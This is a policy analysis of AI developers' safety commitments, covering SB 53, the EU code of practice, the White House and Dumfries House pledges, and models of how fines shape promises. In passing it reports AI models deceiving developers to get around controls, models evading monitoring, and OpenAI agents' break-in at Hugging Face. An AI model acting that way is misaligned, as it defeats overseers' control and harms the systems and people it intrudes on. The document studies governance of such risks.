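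President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Its first deadline is the end of December. By then, each company is supposed to have formed an internal safety team, hired an auditor and announced a timetable for technical controls, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards in place and should aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

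These promises are easier to check than most of the 2023 commitments, because a company either has an auditor on 1 January or does not. Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges be precise and publicly verifiable, and the deadlines partly meet that recommendation. But most of the promises are about having teams and committees, and the companies write the minimum standards themselves. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which did little to cut pollution, also required practices rather than results.

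Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the agreement "a start" and said it was not the only thing the companies would do. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but says it leaves questions unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Trump continues to oppose federal legislation, so the agreement could take some pressure off Congress to act.

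The Dumfries House Principles are vaguer. King Charles III brought AI leaders together in Scotland in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy discussions, published the ten principles on 4 December. They call for AI to serve people and the environment, caution in developing frontier AI, human accountability, and a fair distribution of benefits and burdens. Under the principles, developers should also make models "safe, honest and transparent by design", as LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

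It isn't clear who made these promises. LaCasse describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), mentions only participants from those companies, Amazon and others. Faisal (2026) writes in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* that there is no list of signatories and no enforcement mechanism.

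The foundation defends the principles by saying that it wanted to set out values for judging future choices, not prescribe a regulatory system. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) suggests that critics could later quote the principles back at the companies. That would have some force if a company publicly abandoned human control, but a company could justify almost any ordinary product launch as fair, prudent and good for humanity. The principles carry no fines, so fear of a fine can't explain their vagueness, although the companies' lawyers may still have worried about how a court would use more specific wording.

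### Rewards in place of penalties

Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, argues that governments should reward safety work while there is little political support for punishing companies that neglect it. The proposals include tax credits for safety research, a discount of perhaps 10 per cent for customers who use certified systems, priority in government procurement, and a presidential medal. Arbel also expects rewards to strengthen companies' safety teams and produce the technical knowledge that later rules will need.

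The model for the research credit is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged rich pharmaceutical companies to work on rare diseases. Suppose an AI developer thinks a safety project is worth $90 million, but it would cost $100 million. A 20 per cent credit cuts the cost to $80 million, and the project goes ahead. Hundreds of orphan drugs won approval after the act, but the act also gave their makers seven years of market exclusivity, so the credit alone doesn't explain the approvals.

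The main difficulty is distinguishing safety research from ordinary product development, especially since models often do better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. Arbel proposes audits, and argues that companies already have every reason to invest in capabilities and would gain little from an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy. But a company could also claim the credit for work it would have done anyway, just by describing that work generously.

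Arbel argues that prestige is harder to fake and cites the low injury rates in OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, but a workplace needs a low rate to be admitted. Another of Arbel's examples, the Baldrige award for quality, had an estimated benefit-to-cost ratio of about 820 to 1. Most of the benefit came from companies improving their processes while pursuing the award. A company gains less from a safety test that delays a launch.

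Rewards can crowd out a company's own motives just as fines can. If a tax credit pays for safety research, for example, customers and recruits may be less impressed by the research. But rewards can give companies less reason than fines do to hide accidents, depending on what earns the reward. A credit for research spending gives a company no reason to hide an accident, while a procurement preference for companies with clean records does.

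### How much did competition matter?

Competition probably explains most of Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause. Karnofsky's three reasons are closely connected. A company with no rivals could take several years to secure its weights, which would make that goal achievable. It would also lose less by pausing, so its staff would feel less pressure to find that a model was below a threshold. Competition can therefore weaken a promise even if the company cares as much as before.

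This explanation calls for caution. A company that weakens a promise would rather blame its competitors than its own wish for revenue, and outsiders can't easily tell which is the real reason. Anthropic also acted before the situation it expected had arisen. And the old policy already had an exception for when competitors were careless, so competition alone doesn't explain why the company rewrote the policy instead of waiting to use that exception. Karnofsky says that the old requirements were already distorting daily work, and that abandoning them at the last moment would have sent a worse signal.

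Competition explains much less of the shortfall in the White House commitments. Half of the companies had no public evidence of paying outsiders to report flaws in their AI systems, although such schemes are cheap and reveal little to rivals. None could show that it supported efforts to help citizens understand AI. Vague wording and the lack of any monitoring are more likely reasons. OpenAI's promise of computing power is an intermediate case, because chips that its safety team used were not available for products, but the company could have foreseen this when it promised 20 per cent.

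Developers weakened or only partly kept each of these promises with no fine in place. So a developer that weakens its framework after a penalty takes effect might have weakened it anyway. A fine that applied to every developer could make it easier to keep a promise that risks a developer's lead, but only if the fine was significant compared with losing that lead. Even a small fine might lead a company to set up a scheme for reporting flaws.

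## California's SB 53: fines for breaking one's own safety framework

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in September 2025. Under the act, a large developer writes its own safety framework and can be fined for not following it. If penalties lead companies to promise less, the effect should be fairly easy to find here, because a company can reduce its risk of a fine just by editing its framework.

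### What the act requires

The act covers anyone who trains a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. It places extra duties on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only these developers face its fines, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

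A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

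The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The act doesn't specify where to set the thresholds or how strong the safeguards should be.

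Other duties give the state some evidence about what developers are doing. When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

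All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, since three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. A developer need not report a theft of model weights that has hurt nobody, for example. The fourth kind occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. A California Assembly analysis lists the requirement of actual harm among the amendments that softened the bill.

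Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, which makes reporting less embarrassing. But the act doesn't give developers immunity like the kind pilots get for reporting their own errors. A developer risks a fine if it fails to report, and its reports could help the state show that it broke its framework.

The act also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, federal authorities or their managers if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If a court finds that a disclosure contributed to an employee's punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send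 monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The strength of this protection partly depends on where the company made its promise. Skipping a test that the statutory framework requires violates the act, so an employee can report it without showing that anyone is in danger. If the company promised the test only in another document, the employee may have to show that skipping it was dangerous.

### What a broken promise costs

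Only the Attorney General can sue for the fine, which depends on the violation's severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The act doesn't explain how to count violations, so a developer that released five models without a promised test might have committed one violation or five.

| State | Maximum fine | Share of $500 million in revenue | Usual deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
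| California | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 15 days |
| New York | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.2%, then 0.6% | 72 hours |

New York's RAISE Act punishes repeated violations more heavily and gives companies less time to decide whether to report an incident. Illinois's similar law does not take effect until 2027.

The leading developers are far above the revenue threshold. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents findings by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, cites a report that Anthropic's annualised revenue was nearing $20 billion. At that rate, the company would take in $1 million in about 26 minutes. Gallagher concludes that the fine does little to deter. According to the Assembly's analysis, the bill originally set a maximum of $10 million, which would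 still have been less than five hours of revenue.

The law's modest demands probably helped it pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the most pro-regulatory ones failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

### How a fine can shrink a promise

Suppose a company chooses how strong a safety promise to make, on a scale from 0 to 10. A promise of strength q earns it q units of goodwill from customers, staff and politicians. Stronger promises are harder to keep, so the chance of breaking one is q²/100. If the company breaks its promise, it pays a fine F. Its expected gain is

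q − Fq²/100.

For each unit of strength, making the promise slightly stronger earns 1 unit of goodwill but raises the expected fine by 2Fq/100. The company does best where these two amounts are equal, at q = 50/F, or at q = 10 if 50/F is more than 10. All these numbers are illustrative.

| Fine F | Best promise q | Chance of breaking it | Strength multiplied by the chance of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
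| 5 | 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 25% | 3.75 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 6.25% | 2.3 |

Doubling the fine from 5 to 10 halves the promise. This looks bad, but the company was certain to break the promise of 10, and it keeps the promise of 5 three times out of four. The public loses an impressive document and gains a commitment it can usually rely on. Doubling the fine again does more harm, because the company then gives up promises that it would probably have kept. (If a company does useful work while failing to keep an ambitious promise, dilution costs more than the last column suggests.)

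A legal minimum can stop a company from weakening its promise. Suppose the law requires a promise with a strength of at least 7, and the fine for breaking it is 10. The company would prefer to promise 5, but it has to promise 7, with a 49 per cent chance of breaking the promise and an expected fine of 4.9. Extra safety work that halved the chance of failure would save the company 2.45 in expected fines, so it will do the work if it costs less than that.

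Even without a minimum, a company may do the extra safety work. With a fine of 10, halving the chance of failure raises the company's best promise from 5 to 10 and its expected gain from 2.5 to 5. Companies are therefore most likely to dilute their promises when safety work is expensive or when nobody knows how to do it, as Holden Karnofsky believed was the case for protecting model weights from hostile states.

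A company can also reduce the chance of a fine by making its promise vague, because it's much harder to tell whether the company took "appropriate" precautions than whether it ran a named test before release. Vague wording lowers the expected fine, much as extra safety work does, but costs the company almost nothing.

SB 53's minimum requirements for a framework mostly concern which subjects it covers. The Attorney General can seek a fine if a large developer doesn't publish a "compliant" document, and could probably act against a developer whose framework left out security. It would be much harder to act against one whose framework accurately described weak security.

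### Separate documents for the law

On 19 December 2025, 13 days before the act took effect, Anthropic explained how it would comply. It was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic published a new Frontier Compliance Framework instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. It said the older policy would remain voluntary and describe what it considered best practice, even where this went beyond or differed from the law.

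OpenAI made a similar division on 28 May 2026, when it announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The document is OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it maintains under the European Union's code of practice. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called its existing Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

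Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that the five companies' frameworks still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides. The law may therefore have encouraged companies to write fuller frameworks without making them commit to more.

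The table compares the two companies' legal documents with Anthropic's voluntary policy.

| Subject | Anthropic's compliance framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | OpenAI's compliance framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and sabotage or loss of control | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage and automated research | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control |
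| Halting | No binding safeguards attached to the tiers, according to Gallagher | Conditional promises to delay some extremely capable models | No deployment while OpenAI judges the remaining risk unacceptable |
| Security | A description of how Anthropic protects model weights | A promise to maintain or improve current protections, with further projects for models that can automate research | A list of measures such as encryption, access controls and outside testing |

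The legal documents cover some risks that Anthropic's voluntary policy leaves out. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of the policy removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations, all of which SB 53 covers. But the voluntary policy is more specific about future work. For models that can automate research, Anthropic promises to complete ambitious research projects on security, keep logs of all critical AI development, and search those logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

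In its compliance framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and breaking that promise could lead to a fine. However, OpenAI decides whether the risk is acceptable through what it calls a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. A prosecutor would have a strong case if the company released a model after concluding that the risk was too high, but a weaker one if it had persuaded itself that the risk was acceptable. OpenAI also writes that it "may" ask outside experts for input, so failing to ask them would hardly violate the framework.

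### Do separate documents protect ambition?

Gallagher describes the result as a dual-track system, in which the law binds Anthropic only to its vague commitments and not to its detailed ones. On this reading, the second document protects ambitious promises from fines. That protection may also benefit the public, because if SB 53 had applied to the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's lawyers might have insisted on removing any goal the company could miss.

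The promise model partly supports each reading. Suppose a company publishes a voluntary document and a binding one, customers and staff give it credit for the stronger of the two, and the fine applies only to the binding one. The company can then make a voluntary promise of 10 without risking a fine. Strengthening the binding promise would earn no extra goodwill and would raise the expected fine, so however small the fine, the company does best to make that promise as weak as the law allows. With one document and a fine of 5, the binding promise would have been 10. A legal minimum therefore matters even more when companies can publish two documents.

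Companies also have ordinary administrative reasons for a second document. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean harms such as existential threats, whereas the legal definition starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic also wants to keep the policy focused on its main priorities rather than on every legal duty. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly doesn't depend on the law's computing thresholds. These reasons explain why a company would write a separate document, but not why the legal one would contain weaker promises, since either company could have copied its voluntary commitments into the legal document.

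Two months after the separation, Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. This counts against the more favourable reading, that the separation gave the company room to be ambitious, although competition explains the change better than fear of fines does.

Anthropic has also asked for stricter law. Its June 2026 proposal for federal legislation would require developers to test their models for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they had mitigated those risks, and answer to an agency that could act on the results (Anthropic, 2026). A company that only wanted to avoid enforcement would be unlikely to propose this. But a company risks little by proposing a law that Congress seems unlikely to adopt, and it may accept a rule that also binds its competitors while avoiding one that in practice binds only itself.

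### Watching the promises change

Anthropic argued in December 2025 that SB 53 would stop companies from abandoning transparency practices "quietly" as competition intensified. The act requires developers to justify each material change to their required safety frameworks, but not to list what changed.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of developers' voluntary frameworks and compared each change with the developer's own account of the revision. About 64 per cent of material changes were "silent", meaning that a reader could not learn from the account both that the particular commitment had changed and in which direction. Changes that weakened or deleted a commitment were silent more often (70 per cent) than changes that strengthened one (52 per cent). Under a more lenient test, which counted any mention of the general type of commitment as disclosure,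 30 per cent of material changes were silent.

Three-quarters of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. This figure may somewhat overstate the decline, because Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if one part became stronger and another weaker. An AI system also classified the changes first, and Zhu individually checked about a third of the results. The pooled figure can't show whether fines caused the weakening, but it shows that developers often weaken their commitments and that readers can easily miss it.

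Anthropic's voluntary policy is easier to audit than the compliance framework the law requires. Since version 2.2 of the voluntary policy, the company has published a marked-up copy of every revision, showing each changed word. The compliance framework went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and Anthropic withdrew the first three from its website. Readers can see an itemised list of changes but have no earlier texts to check it against.

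### False statements about a voluntary promise

A company can't keep its voluntary promises entirely outside SB 53. The act bans large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with the legal framework. It also bans any frontier developer from making such statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, whether or not the statements concern the legal framework.

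A large developer could be fined for writing in its voluntary policy that it screens every request for help with biological weapons when it has switched the screening off, even if its compliance framework never mentions screening. But if it promises to improve its screening next year and then changes its mind, the original statement was not necessarily false. The state would probably have to show that the company never intended to keep the promise or had no reasonable basis for making it. The act also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, an exemption that legislators added by amendment.

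The ban therefore covers lies about present practice much better than broken plans. Statements about present practice are an important part of these policies. Zhu counts sentences such as "we test every model" among the strongest commitments, because in a policy they describe a standing rule. A cautious lawyer might respond to the ban by rewriting such sentences as goals, which would weaken the voluntary document even though nobody can fine the company for failing to follow it.

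### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, soon after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" in cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. OpenAI announced in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

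OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, though two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that it was not. OpenAI said it had meant these safeguards to apply only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods. This condition has some logic, since a misaligned model can probably do more damage if it can work alone for longer. But OpenAI also admitted that it had no robust way to evaluate this ability, so safeguards that depend on it may never take effect.

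Gallagher accuses OpenAI of breaking the Preparedness Framework, but not specifically of breaking SB 53, and mentions no official response. No independent body can settle such a dispute before a model's release. The Attorney General could seek a fine afterwards, but only if the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legal framework at the time, or if the company had made a misleading statement. (California did sue OpenAI that November, over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.)

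The same complaint would be harder to bring under the compliance framework that OpenAI published in May. Its tiers for loss of control describe abilities such as evading monitoring, but they don't specify which safeguards each tier requires, and OpenAI calls most of the tiers exploratory. OpenAI doesn't link the framework to the dispute, and it also had to prepare for European rules, so the timing is only weak evidence that it wanted to avoid another accusation.

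Google had a dispute over a different term the same month. Its framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities" or materially better performance. On 12 February it updated its Deep Think reasoning mode, which scored 84.6 per cent on a test where its Gemini 3 Pro model had scored 31.1 per cent. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said it had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate documentation, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

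SB 53 requires a public report when a developer releases a new or "substantially modified" model. But each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. Companies can therefore influence both when they must publish evidence and which promises the state can use it to enforce.

xAI's experience suggests that precise promises are the most exposed. In August 2025, before California passed the act, the company promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. It subsequently released another model that scored 49 per cent. Anyone could compare these scores with the limit. If xAI had faced a fine, it might have improved the coding model, but it could also have deleted the number.

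### Is it enough to trust and verify?

The Midas Project's main objection to SB 53 and similar laws is that they require companies to follow their own safety frameworks but don't require those frameworks to be adequate. Gallagher argues that outside audits wouldn't solve this, because an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, since the framework is easy to follow. Gallagher would prefer something like American accounting, where an expert private body writes the standards that companies must meet and a government agency oversees that body.

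There is a case for leaving the standards open at first. Gallagher reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball considers this flexibility arguably a strength, because AI changes too quickly for officials to specify the best practices. In *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and their co-authors call this difficulty an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts too early may lock in ineffective rules and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. They defend SB 53 as a way of producing evidence for later policy, and think California still has to work out how detailed frameworks should be.

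A compliance framework that promises little could itself be useful evidence. If a company makes a promise in its voluntary policy but leaves it out of its compliance framework, legislators learn that the company doesn't want to be punished for breaking it. They can then ask whether the promise is unrealistic or merely inconvenient.

The argument depends on the state being able to verify what companies tell it, and the act gives it limited means to do so. Developers must describe how they use outside assessors but don't have to hire any, and the act doesn't provide for routine inspections. The state relies mainly on companies' own summaries, incident reports and employees who come forward. This is a serious weakness, because American factories were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators watched them closely. *Trust but Verify* accepts that California needs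 to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

A clearer legal minimum would reduce the dilution of safety frameworks without having to prescribe a particular test. California could require every framework to name the tests a developer will run, the result that would stop a release, and the person who decides. Companies could still choose different tests, and a regulator could tell whether they had followed their own frameworks. But companies might choose tests they expected to pass, so someone would eventually have to judge the tests themselves.

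### A model in which punishable promises work

In theory, voluntary promises backed by sanctions can work very well. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between pairs of developers who choose whether to take safety precautions. Precautions take more resources and slow a developer down, but skipping them may cause a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains.

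Suppose cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and carries a 50 per cent chance of disaster. The table shows a developer's expected gain as a share of the prize, adjusted for how soon the prize arrives. It leaves out the small costs and earnings along the way.

| This developer | If its rival is careful | If its rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Is careful | 0.50 | 0 |
| Cuts corners | 0.75 | 0.375 |

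A developer gains more by cutting corners, whatever its rival does. But each would expect to gain 0.5 if both were careful, compared with 0.375 if both cut corners. At this speed, private and collective interests conflict when the chance of disaster is between about 33 and 78 per cent. Below that range, the two developers' total gain is higher when both move fast, so punishing every risk reduces it. Above that range, developers who imitate the more successful ones learn to be careful without being punished.

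A regulator may not know which of these situations it faces. Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to pledge to be careful. The pledge takes effect only if both developers agree to it. A developer that refuses can cut corners without punishment, but a rival that was willing to pledge will usually cut corners too. If a developer breaks the pledge, either the other developer or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down.

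Han and colleagues found that these pledges led to socially beneficial outcomes in every version of the short race they considered. Where private and collective interests conflicted, the pledges produced more safety than punishment alone. The developers in the model have no sense of duty, so the model can't show whether sanctions would crowd it out. But it gives a reason to punish broken promises even if some crowding out occurs, because punishment lets developers trust one another's pledges more.

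In the model, developers choose whether to pledge to be careful at every step, but they can't change what the pledge requires. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework but lets them choose most of its content. They can therefore respond to a fine by promising less, which matters a great deal for dilution.

The sanctions also differ. The punishment in the model slows a developer down, which takes away what it gained by cutting corners, whereas a $1 million fine barely affects its speed. A compulsory delay to its next release would be closer to the model's punishment. Han and colleagues also count only the developers' own gains and losses. In their model, a risk-taker that has a disaster loses its prize but harms nobody outside the race, so their definition of "socially beneficial" leaves out the victims that SB 53 is meant to protect.

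In the model, a pledge binds a developer only if its rival is bound too. SB 53 enforces each company's framework whether or not its competitors have promised anything comparable, which gives a careful company another reason to keep its legal promises modest. Making each company's promises conditional on its competitors' would remove that reason, but one developer's refusal could then release all the others.

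## The EU's code of practice: a voluntary code backed by fines

California can fine a large developer for breaking a safety framework that the developer wrote itself. The European Union instead offers developers a code written by independent experts, which they can refuse to sign but can't edit. It enforces the law behind the code with much larger fines than California's.

The EU's AI Act has set binding duties for providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The code of practice, published in July 2025, describes ways to meet these duties in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *The General-Purpose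 AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, notes that the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show how they do so. According to the *General FAQ* of the European Commission, the EU's executive, they may also get more requests for information and for access to their models. For signatories, who can withdraw at any time, the Commission concentrates on whether they follow the code. It promised to treat early signatories as acting in good faith if they needed time to put everything in place.

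### Three per cent of turnover

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, or about 11 days of revenue. California's maximum of $1 million would be less than half an hour of the same company's revenue. California can fine each violation separately, but it would have to prove roughly 600 violations to reach the European figure.

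The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in principle lose 30 per cent of a year's revenue.

These are maximums, and the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and what fine would be proportionate. But if a company with a turnover of €20 billion saw only a 1 per cent chance of the maximum fine, its expected penalty would still be €6 million, several times what it would pay if it were certain to be fined once in California. European fines are therefore large enough to avoid the damage that token fines do in the effort model, as long as companies believe that the Commission will impose them.

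A provider risks a fine if it intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, gives misleading information, or refuses the Commission access to a model. Breaking the code is not itself grounds for a fine. The Commission must take a provider's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, but the article on fines doesn't specify whether breaking them raises the amount or keeping them lowers it.

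*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) also lets the Commission act faster by ordering urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and it finds an apparent breach. Such an order would slow a developer down, like the punishment in Han and colleagues' race model. Models already on the market when the duties began generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

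### Who signed, and why

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) says that the code builds on safety and transparency work the company had already done. Google signed despite warning that the code could slow AI development in Europe.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and that the copyright provisions went too far. Meta refused to sign at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

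The fines probably gave companies a reason to sign. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion, which could be fined up to €600 million, thinks that signing would cut its chance of the maximum fine from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Signing would then save it €6 million in expected fines. If the maximum were $1 million, signing would save it $10,000, which might be less than a lawyer would charge to study the code.

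It is much harder to tell how many companies signed for this reason. Every provider faces the same fines whether or not it signs, so there is no comparison group that was offered the code without the fines. The number of signatories doesn't help much, because the White House and Seoul commitments each attracted 16 companies with no fines.

Meta's choices are more informative. It signed the White House commitments in 2023 and the Joint Commitment in 2026, neither of which carried a fine, but it rejected the European code. We would expect this if companies sign more readily when they can't be fined for breaking a promise. But fines may not explain the refusal, since refusing did not reduce the fine Meta could receive, and the code covers copyright, which the American pledges did not.

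xAI's partial signature is a visible kind of promise dilution. Anyone can see from the Commission's list which chapters the company left out, whereas a reader has to compare versions to notice that a company has deleted a sentence from its own framework. Offering the chapters separately may also have helped safety, since xAI might have rejected a single document because of its copyright rules.

### What the code added to earlier practice

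METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what the code could mean in practice. METR wrote it for an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the code's safety chapter and partly on existing company policies, and marked which passages came from the code, from SB 53 or from neither. METR warns that the example may not fully comply with the code. Several of its duties go further than what most companies had previously promised or visibly done.

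- **Reports to a regulator.** A developer gives the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market. Few signatories of the White House commitments could show that they shared information with the government.
- **Repeated assessment.** A developer assesses its most capable models again at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant has changed since its last report.
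- **Outside evaluators.** They get access to the most capable versions of a model, including versions with minimal safeguards, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed. SB 53 only requires developers to describe how they use outsiders.
- **Harmful manipulation.** A developer assesses whether its model could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the main risks in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, three months before the code came out. Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation that September.

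The timing of Google's change is consistent with the code having influenced it, but the company might have made the change anyway. Anthropic's voluntary policy has since caught up on repeated assessment, with risk reports every three to six months.

The code leaves some of the hardest choices to companies. METR points out that the code doesn't prescribe risk tiers or the safeguards for each tier, so a developer can still set a threshold that its models are unlikely to reach soon. The code does require a "state-of-the-art" framework, which it defines as going beyond best practice. That requirement could become stricter as the field improves, but a company might hesitate to be the first to adopt an expensive safeguard if regulators could later expect the company to keep it permanently.

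On paper, signing the code added to companies' voluntary commitments, because OpenAI and Anthropic both kept their older policies alongside their legal frameworks. But there are signs that the legal frameworks are replacing the voluntary policies on particular subjects. Anthropic, for example, dropped nuclear and cyber risks from its voluntary policy but still covers them in its legal framework. Moving a promise from a voluntary document to an enforceable one could make it stronger, provided the new version is as specific as the old one.

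### Which company should have the duty?

The code's safety chapter applies to companies that build general-purpose models. Governments could instead regulate the businesses that adapt those models for uses such as medicine or law. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a formal model to show why it matters which group is regulated.

The model has two players. A "generalist" builds a general-purpose model and chooses how much to invest in its performance and its safety. A "specialist" then decides how much to add to each before selling the product, and the two share the revenue. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the generalist's model, for the finished product, or for both.

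A simplified version that includes only safety shows how a rule can backfire. Suppose each unit of safety in the finished product brings in revenue of 8, which the two companies split equally, and adding x units costs a company x². With no rule, each company adds 2 units, because another unit would cost it more than the 4 it would earn.

| Rule | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
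|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Finished product must reach 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 14 | 1.75 |
| Generalist must add 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| Generalist must add 3 and finished product must reach 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 15 | 15 |

A requirement of 3.5 makes the product less safe, even though the product already reaches 4 without it. Under the requirement, the generalist can count on the specialist to do whatever work is left. If the generalist adds nothing, its share of the revenue falls from 16 to 14, but it saves its entire cost of 4. The specialist still makes a small profit by doing all the work, so it complies, and the product's safety falls from 4 to 3.5.

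In this example, a requirement below 3 would change nothing, because the generalist would lose more revenue than it saved. A requirement somewhat above 4 would make the product safer, but one that was too high could drive the specialist out of the market. More generally, Laufer and colleagues find that a rule backfires only if it requires no more safety than the companies would have provided anyway. They prove that rules that backfire exist for a broad class of cost functions. In their model, a rule that applies only to the generalist never backfires.

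Strong rules for both companies can work even better. In the last row of the table, both earn more than they did with no rule, because each wants the other to invest more in safety, and under the rule each can count on the other to do its share.

Crowding out cannot explain the fall in safety from 4 to 3.5 after the new regulation, because both companies care only about profit from the start (v is zero in the effort model). An observer who saw the fall might still blame crowding out and recommend a larger penalty. A larger penalty would have no effect here, because the specialist is already complying. Raising the requirement or extending it to the generalist would help.

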